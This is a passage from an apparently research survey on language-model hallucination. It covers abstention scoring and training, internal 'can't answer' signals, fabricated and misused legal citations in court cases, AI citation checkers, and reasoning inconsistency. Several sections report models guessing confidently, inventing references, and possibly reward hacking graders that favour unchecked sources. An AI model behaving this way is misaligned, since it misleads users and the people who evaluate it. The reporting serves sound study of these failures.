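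| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions each model got wrong. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. It also cut errors by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

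With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, but partly because the method changed. When the stated penalty was 0, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining stopped lowering scores. The second column matters as much, because it shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to make the check worthwhile even when the model wasn't told about it.

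Stating the rule also lets a model adjust its own behaviour. At a penalty of 1, the instruction alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess.

The models adjusted too little when the stakes were high. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

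Open rubrics are also slightly artificial because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well with a stated threshold and still give confident guesses in ordinary use. The scoring also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1931", which a knowledgeable person would often give.

### Training that rewards abstention

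Developers can also build the incentive into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with reinforcement learning. The questions came from medical entrance exams, and the models could choose one of four answers or "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount the researchers varied.

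If abstaining earns a reward of *r*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold is 25% when the reward is −0.5, which matches the success rate of a random guess among four options, and 65% when the reward is 0.3. Qwen's behaviour moved in the direction this formula predicts.

| Qwen-3-4B | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
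| Untrained, no option to abstain | n/a | 67.5% | 32.5% | n/a |
| Untrained, with the option | n/a | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Reward −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Reward −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Reward 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Reward 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The highest reward cut wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are. If each wrong answer loses one point, the trained model and the untrained one that could abstain score almost the same, at 37.7 and 38.1 points per hundred questions. If each wrong answer loses three points, the trained model scores 17.1 and the untrained one −16.5. The training would therefore suit a medical reference tool better than a quiz.

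Granite handled the same incentives badly, abstaining on every question at a reward of 0.3. Abstaining was sensible given that it got only 47% right and could not identify which answers were correct, because answering everything would have earned less than zero on average. Rewarding abstention helps only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be correct.

On open-ended competition mathematics questions, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model never abstained afterwards. To fix this, Jha and colleagues trained the model before reinforcement learning on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". In the best setting, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26% and correct ones from 50% to 35%. All of these figures are rough, because the test sets held only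 about 100 questions, and chance alone could move a result by up to ten points. Larger models may better separate questions they can answer from those they can't, and so lose fewer correct answers.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The benchmark company Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error lowers the score and an abstention leaves it unchanged. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

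The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it didn't get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, or about 25% of those it attempted.

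Because this denominator excludes correct answers, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 67%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, which is useful for studying guessing, but it is a poor measure of how often a user will meet a false statement.

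A very low hallucination rate can also come from a model that has learned few facts and rarely answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a main score of zero.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a main score of 67. The gap between those numbers implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Allowing for rounding, its hallucination rate is therefore between about 51% and 63%, which means that even the best-scoring model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions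 it doesn't answer correctly.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting ties with Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting for the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, 4%. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three main scores, all at least 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gets at most about 66% of questions right, at least 12 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, but it is wrong on at most about 5% of all questions.

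Which behaviour is better again depends on the penalty. The test's penalty of 1 favours Claude Fable 5.2. If each error lost 9 points, the same answers would score about −29, worse than if it had answered nothing. Across 86 models, the average difference in score between private and public questions was 0.2 points. Memorising the public questions therefore doesn't seem to have helped much, which is one reason to trust the measurements.

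### How far benchmarks cause the guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores perpetuate hallucination because developers use them to choose models and training methods. They prove that guessing maximises accuracy, but the proof doesn't show whether any laboratory or model follows that strategy.

Experiments support two links in the argument. The consistency check shows that a model can improve and yet score lower on accuracy. The work on Qwen shows more directly that rewards affect how often a model guesses, since Qwen's abstentions rose from 0% to 41% when only the reward for abstaining changed. The proof applies to training rewards as well as leaderboards. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers will favour guessing, even if the developer ignores leaderboards.

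The remaining step in the argument, that leaderboards influence what laboratories do, is a plausible inference. Developers publish their results on many of the benchmarks in the survey, and Google gave SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure for Gemini 3, although the test's designers had not intended it as one. Artificial Analysis makes the same argument about laboratories, but it has an interest in the matter because it offers its own benchmark as a remedy. Three of the four researchers behind the proof work or have worked for OpenAI, so they may well know how laboratories make such decisions, but their paper does not document any.

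Accuracy scoring probably does more to slow the correction of guessing than to cause it. Base models would confabulate even without leaderboards, because some facts appear only once in their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Google and Anthropic compete on the same leaderboards, yet their newest models behave almost oppositely when they lack an answer. A shared incentive can't explain that difference, so the developers' own choices must matter a great deal.

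Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index. This change to a prominent ranking offers a partial test of the incentive argument. If the argument is right, models should guess less as developers respond to the change.

The early evidence is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 came out almost a year after the test did, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. It gained 1.8 points of accuracy but added about as many points of error. With a penalty of 1 for each error, its main score didn't move, so that score gives a developer no reason to prefer either model. A stronger experiment would train several copies of one large model, then compare the copy chosen by accuracy with the copy chosen by a penalised score.

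### Signals inside the model

Incentives may explain why a trained model tends to answer, but not the internal process that leads it to do so. Researchers have found that models often give an answer despite internal signs that they lack one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking at its internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, a group of features that favours declining to answer is active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default. Asking which sport Michael Jordan played activates them, and the model answers "basketball". The default stays active for "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the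 model made up an answer.

This arrangement fails when the model has seen a name often but has not learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues had already found related signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening the signal for a known entity made a model invent details about entities that don't exist, and strengthening the signal for an unknown entity made it decline questions about real ones. They located the signals with tools trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused a mechanism from pretraining.

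Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model still answers when its internal state indicates that it shouldn't. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. They compared the scores a model gave, just before writing its first token, to the most likely token that begins an answer and the most likely token that begins an abstention. Which of the two scored higher matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

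The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions to decline. However, it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component that make up these models. They tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and close them all in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act mostly in the last fifth of the model, often too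 weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

Amplifying the components supports this account. When the researchers made the abstention components up to three times as strong, wrongful answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

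However, these labels oversimplify what the components do. Removing the answering components made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way. Those components seem to help tell the two kinds of question apart as well as push the models towards an answer.

A small separate network that took the circuit's activity as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Abstention training made Qwen lose many correct answers, but these results suggest that better use of signals already in the model could reduce errors without losing as many.

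In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default and familiarity overrides it, whereas in the ten open models a push towards answering builds up first and a correction comes late. This difference could come from the models, the methods or the questions, since a question about an unknown person differs from one that nobody can answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not explain why a model invents a meaning for PGGB, which has a correct one.

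## Citation fabrication and misused sources

A language model that hasn't learned a reference can produce a guess instead, just as it can with a person's birthday. It can also cite a real source for a claim that isn't in it. Much of the best evidence on both errors comes from courts, where lawyers check their opponents' citations and judges record the results.

### Five kinds of bad citation

US lawyers cite cases in a fixed pattern, such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". Aves and Shah are the two sides. F.2d is a reporter, which is a series of printed decisions. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The brackets contain the court and the year. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others look right.

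In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) divide bad legal citations into five categories. The wrong-page example in the table is an error they planted in a real brief for a test, and the other examples come from court filings.

| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No such work | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". | The case does not exist. |
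| Name and reference from two different works | A lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* under the database number 2019 WL 1396975. | The number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Wrong page | "830 F.3d at 511" | The passage is on page 514. |
| Invented quotation | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts "to police themselves". | The quotation is not in the decision. |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what someone suing for defamation must show about the words used. | The decision says nothing on that point. |

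The first two kinds are fabricated citations, because no work matches the whole reference. The other three are misused sources, because the work exists but doesn't contain the claimed words or ruling, or has them on another page.

A citation can contain a wrong detail without being fabricated. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counts a citation as real if the work exists but the year or journal is wrong, and as fabricated if it pairs a real title with another work's authors. People make small errors too. Patty Liu and colleagues found more than ten in briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, including a reference to volume 587 of a reporter that should have been to volume 567. A wrong digit alone is therefore poor evidence that a model wrote the citation.

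### Three court cases

The best-known case of invented works is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023 after lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order from Delaware's Court of Chancery, quotes the New York court's holding that a "fake opinion is not 'existing law'". This matters because US lawyers who sign a filing certify that existing law supports their arguments. The New York court also found bad faith, because the lawyers kept defending the fake decisions after their opponents had reported that they didn't exist.

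In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service in England cited an invented case in her decision to continue prosecuting a child, who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Her written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly number 3529 of 2024 in the criminal division of the Court of Appeal. The child's lawyers received the record in October and found that the case did not exist.

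The High Court gave its ruling in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* on 29 October 2026. The prosecutor had said that she meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error didn't change the outcome. The link to AI is less certain than in *Mata*, because it rests on the Guardian's understanding that the reference had appeared in an AI answer to an internet search.

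In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January 2026 containing fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. They filed a corrected version the day after their opponents pointed this out, but Judge Will found that they had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the false statements. The correction turned invented quotations into unsupported claims about real decisions.

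For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, but it doesn't contain that principle. The plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Looking up the case name would confirm that the decision exists, but not that it supports the argument.

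*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court ruled on sanctions on 13 November. *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026) adds that the judge did not penalise the firm.

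### How well AI checkers find each kind

Patty Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could find these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs in US federal appeals courts and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements generated by language models about what real cases had decided, and checked each by hand. Five models examined the excerpts using the researchers' own search procedure, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same task in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. All six systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions.

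The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind that each system found in the 390 test excerpts. The last row gives the percentage of each system's warnings that were correct.

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No such work | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 58.1 | 93.5 |
| Name and reference mismatched | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 83.8 |
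| Wrong page | 52.8 | 18.9 | 50.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| Invented quotation | 95.2 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 |
| Claim not supported | 83.2 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| Correct warnings | 40.8 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 12.0 | 76.1 |

GPT-5 found the most errors overall, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About three in four of Claude Opus 4.8's warnings were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

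The perfect scores for non-existent works probably overstate how well the systems detect them. The researchers made those citations by naming reporters that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series, as with *R v J*. The checker then has to decide whether the case is fictitious or merely missing from its database, which was hard for the systems. Of 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't list, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 10.9%.

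Missing data explains much of the poor results for wrong pages. Many page numbers are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two subscription databases, and about a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The planted misquotations, by contrast, were subtle because the researchers changed only one or two words to synonyms. An entirely invented sentence should be easier to catch if the checker has the full decision.

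Checking whether a court decision supports a claim requires finding the decision and understanding it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, so the models did not have to search. The models judged whether each of 3,396 short claims was supported, contradicted or not found in the text. The best model was 97% accurate. By comparison, GPT-5 found 83.2% of unsupported claims when it had to search. The tasks differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of searching, but it suggests that access to the text matters a great deal.

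Even with the full text, the models sometimes accepted unsupported claims. They detected missing support less reliably than contradiction, and their performance fell most on claims that introduced a plausible precedent the decision never mentioned. The *Perconti* error was the harder kind to detect, because the principle was absent from the decision.

### Why references are easy to imitate and hard to recall

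Every US case citation gives the names, volume, reporter, page, court and year in the same order, so a model gets constant practice at predicting what kind of item comes next. But the items themselves are mostly arbitrary. Nothing about a dispute between Aves and Shah implies volume 997 or page 762. A model that has learned the format but not the details of a citation will fill in a likely number.

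A citation also has several arbitrary parts, and a model can get any of them wrong. If it recalled each of five parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole citation right only 77% of the time. This may help explain why models invent references to well-known papers and cases. Other documents often repeat a title or case name, but less often the page numbers and full list of authors.

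The parts of a citation constrain one another to some extent. For instance, publishers issue the volumes of a case reporter in order, so the year of a decision narrows down the volume. A model that has learned this will make fewer absurd errors, but its remaining errors will be more convincing.

Models can learn a citation format well enough to look right more easily than they can learn it exactly. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave six flagship models complete and correct details of legal sources and asked for citations in the standard US format. The share of exactly correct citations ranged from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. The marking was strict enough to count a missing italic as an error, and most readers would not notice many of these errors.

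A model can also replace correct content with invented content. Dahl and Martínez describe a lawyer at Latham & Watkins who asked a chatbot to format a citation in April 2025. She gave it the correct title, year and link, and asked only for formatting. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and she filed the result in court. Missing knowledge can't explain this error, because the prompt contained the answer. The model apparently generated a likely reference instead of copying the one she had supplied.

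If arbitrary content is the main difficulty, models should do better with references that appear many times in their training data. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to essay questions from the exam, and a law graduate checked every law and court precedent in them. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%).

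This is probably because lawyers and textbooks repeatedly cite the main articles of a legal code, while most individual decisions get far less attention. Choi and colleagues did not measure how often each source appears in training data, so this explanation is an inference. Supplying the relevant statutes also cut the share of hallucinated mentions compared with a prompt that gave only sample answers. The share fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

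These figures are not a forecast for current products, because all three models are old and o3 alone produced about 80% of the hallucinations. The published breakdown by model doesn't separate laws from precedents, so the gap between the two is unknown for any single model. The percentages include misused sources as well as fabricated citations, because the graduate also marked a mention as a hallucination if it quoted a real law or precedent wrongly.

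### Fabrication before and after post-training

Missing knowledge explains why a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it offers one at all. One possible explanation is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If the people or programs that grade answers in training prefer answers with sources but don't check them, they may reward invented references as much as real ones. Naboulsi tested this idea, registering the predictions before asking the models any questions.

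The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known sources, a third about real but obscure sources with 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that don't exist. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave similarly with obscure and non-existent ones, since it can produce neither. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for the obscure sources, where a real answer exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it.

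In the main experiment, Naboulsi tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from two sizes of Llama 3.1 and from OLMo 2, all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had four checkpoints, the base model and one from each of three successive stages of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Naboulsi then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

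For obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. The base figure is low because base models seldom cite anything, and an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. A neutral prompt contained only the question, and another asked for at least two citations. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, two of them from Qwen2.5-72B, and repeated the analysis on all 15. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

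| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, in the set of 12 | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.27 |
| Post-trained, in the set of 12 | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.52 |
| Base, in the set of 15 | 11.87% | 10.08% | −1.79 |
| Post-trained, in the set of 15 | 35.16% | 74.91% | +39.75 |

The effect that Naboulsi had predicted is the change for post-trained models minus the change for base models. It was 47.8 percentage points with 12 checkpoints and 41.5 with 15. The drop comes almost entirely from the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which, like the post-trained models, fabricated more when asked for sources. Naboulsi could not explain why. The rise in post-trained models barely changed between the two analyses, so it is the more dependable finding.

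Longer answers do not explain why requests for sources increase fabrication. When a prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources, post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers, compared with 73.8% for the citation prompt, a gap of 28.4 points. The gap was smaller, but still 12.6 points, under the method Naboulsi had registered in advance, which accepted every citation the databases had matched. A hand check of 20 such matches found only 12 to be right, so Naboulsi had 6,852 of the matched citations judged again.

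With 12 checkpoints, post-training raised fabrication about as steeply for obscure sources as for well-known ones, contrary to the prediction that the rise would be steeper for obscure sources. That test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known sources. The rise therefore seems to be general rather than concentrated in obscure sources.

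### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number, format and whether the authors' names looked plausible, to test what a reward would favour if it didn't check sources. When the program compared a base model's answer with a post-trained model's, the post-trained answer scored higher in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. A grader that rewards sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, mainly because they cite more. The experiment doesn't show that any developer used such a grader.

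Instruction-following could explain the same behaviour. A post-trained model asked for two sources supplies two, whether or not it can produce real ones. Consistent with this, 31.9% of answers included any citation when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

The timing also favours instruction-following as the explanation for at least the largest increase. Most of the rise appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The odds of fabrication were then about 10 times those of the base model. They reached about 17 times after training on preferences and did not rise further in the final stage. Imitating examples involves no reward to exploit, so reward hacking in the strict sense cannot explain the first increase, though it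 might explain the smaller second one. The examples could still have taught the model to fabricate citations if the people who chose them liked answers with references and didn't check that the references were real.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, which seems right. To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, for example rewarding one copy for every citation and another only for citations that exist.

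A smaller experiment applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the model wrote each citation. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The model's activity therefore differs between real and invented references, much as other models' activity does between answerable and unanswerable questions, but this does not establish that the model knows a reference is fake.

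The absolute rates in the study are rough. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labeled by hand, the checking process caught about 78% of the fabrications, and about 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were. The process never marked a real source as misused, so the results concern fabrication alone. The most important limitation is that the models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and Naboulsi tested no frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading companies. A rate of 57% or 74% is therefore little evidence of how those systems perform, especially when they can search the web.

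### Rates in chatbots and legal tools

Early chatbots often invented references. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Retrieval reduces the need to remember a reference, but it did not make legal research tools reliable. Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial tools that could search a case database still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Choi and colleagues describe that figure as a general hallucination rate, so it doesn't measure how many of the cited cases were invented.

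Patty Liu and colleagues provide newer figures for legal drafting without a specialist tool. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, meaning that the case didn't exist or its name and reference didn't match. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025.

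Chance is unlikely to explain that rise, but its cause is unclear. Newer models rely less on famous precedents, and citing more obscure cases may lead to more errors, but the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all and included the model with the lowest error rate. The 6.57% measurement is recent, but it isn't the rate for ChatGPT today because OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

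A low error rate per citation can still affect many documents. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one bad citation at a rate of 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations in each document. The researchers counted only missing and mismatched cases, so the figures leave out wrong pages, invented quotations and cases like *Perconti*.

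Counts of court cases are a weaker measure of how often models fail. Patty Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed cases, which reached 100 on 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Such totals grow when more people use chatbots or more lawyers look for errors, even if the models improve. They also leave out undetected errors and those in unpublished lower-court decisions.

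## Logical inconsistency in answers and reasoning

A careful reader can often find a logical inconsistency without looking anything up, because the evidence is in the conversation, whereas exposing a fabricated citation requires a catalogue or database.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

The table shows five kinds, using invented answers about Marta Oldenkamp's lock. Construction of the lock began in 1926, and it opened in 1931.

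| Kind | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Contradiction within an answer | "The lock opened in 1931. In the two years after its opening in 1929, it carried little traffic." |
| Contradiction between answers | Asked for the opening year, the model answers "1931". Asked whether the lock opened before 1930, it answers "yes". |
| A step that does not follow | "All of Marta Oldenkamp's locks have steel gates. This lock has steel gates, so she designed it." |
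| A conclusion at odds with the model's own reasoning | "1926 plus five is 1931, so the answer is 1929." |
| An ignored condition | The user mentions that the lock is closed for repairs and asks for a boat route. The model's route goes through the lock. |

A reader who asks a question only once can miss a contradiction between answers. Readers can also easily overlook that an answer ignores a condition in the question, because the answer may read well until they compare the two.

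A consistent answer can still be false. If a lock opened in 1931, the answer "Building began in 1926 and took eight years, so the lock opened in 1934" is wrong, although its arithmetic is correct. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, a problem that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines. A true answer can rest on bad reasoning. "Building began in 1926 and took four years, so the lock opened in 1931" gives the right year, but 1926 plus four is 1930. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) calls a correct answer with invalid or irrelevant reasoning a "lucky guess".

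In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often models gave right answers to physics questions despite false steps in their reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard questions in numbered steps, and judged the answers separately from the steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false steps, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite a false step. About 16% of the right answers included a false step. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the researchers recorded the first false statement whether or not the answer depended on it.

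### Early mistakes and snowballing

A model predicts each token from the text so far, so if it begins an answer with a mistaken "No", it is likely to go on to explain why "No" is right. Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues named this effect snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023).

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Answering them takes several steps of reasoning, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through any of them. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

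The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge does not explain most of these errors. A bias towards "no" might explain part of the result, since "no" was usually the correct reply to the follow-up questions, but it can't explain all of it. GPT-4 had claimed that Senator John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately it named the correct college, Bowdoin.

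GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the original questions right, and ChatGPT got 39.9%. These scores are a poor guide to the models' general accuracy, because every question within a set had the same correct answer. A model that tended to give the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. Today's reasoning models reason step by step by default, so the 2023 error rates are mainly of historical interest. However, these models can make the early mistake in their reasoning instead. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too.

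*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution but rejected it and went back to its first idea. In 86% of those attempts, the model also made up an observation. The sample is small, but it shows how a reasoning error can lead a model to confabulate even after it has found the right answer.

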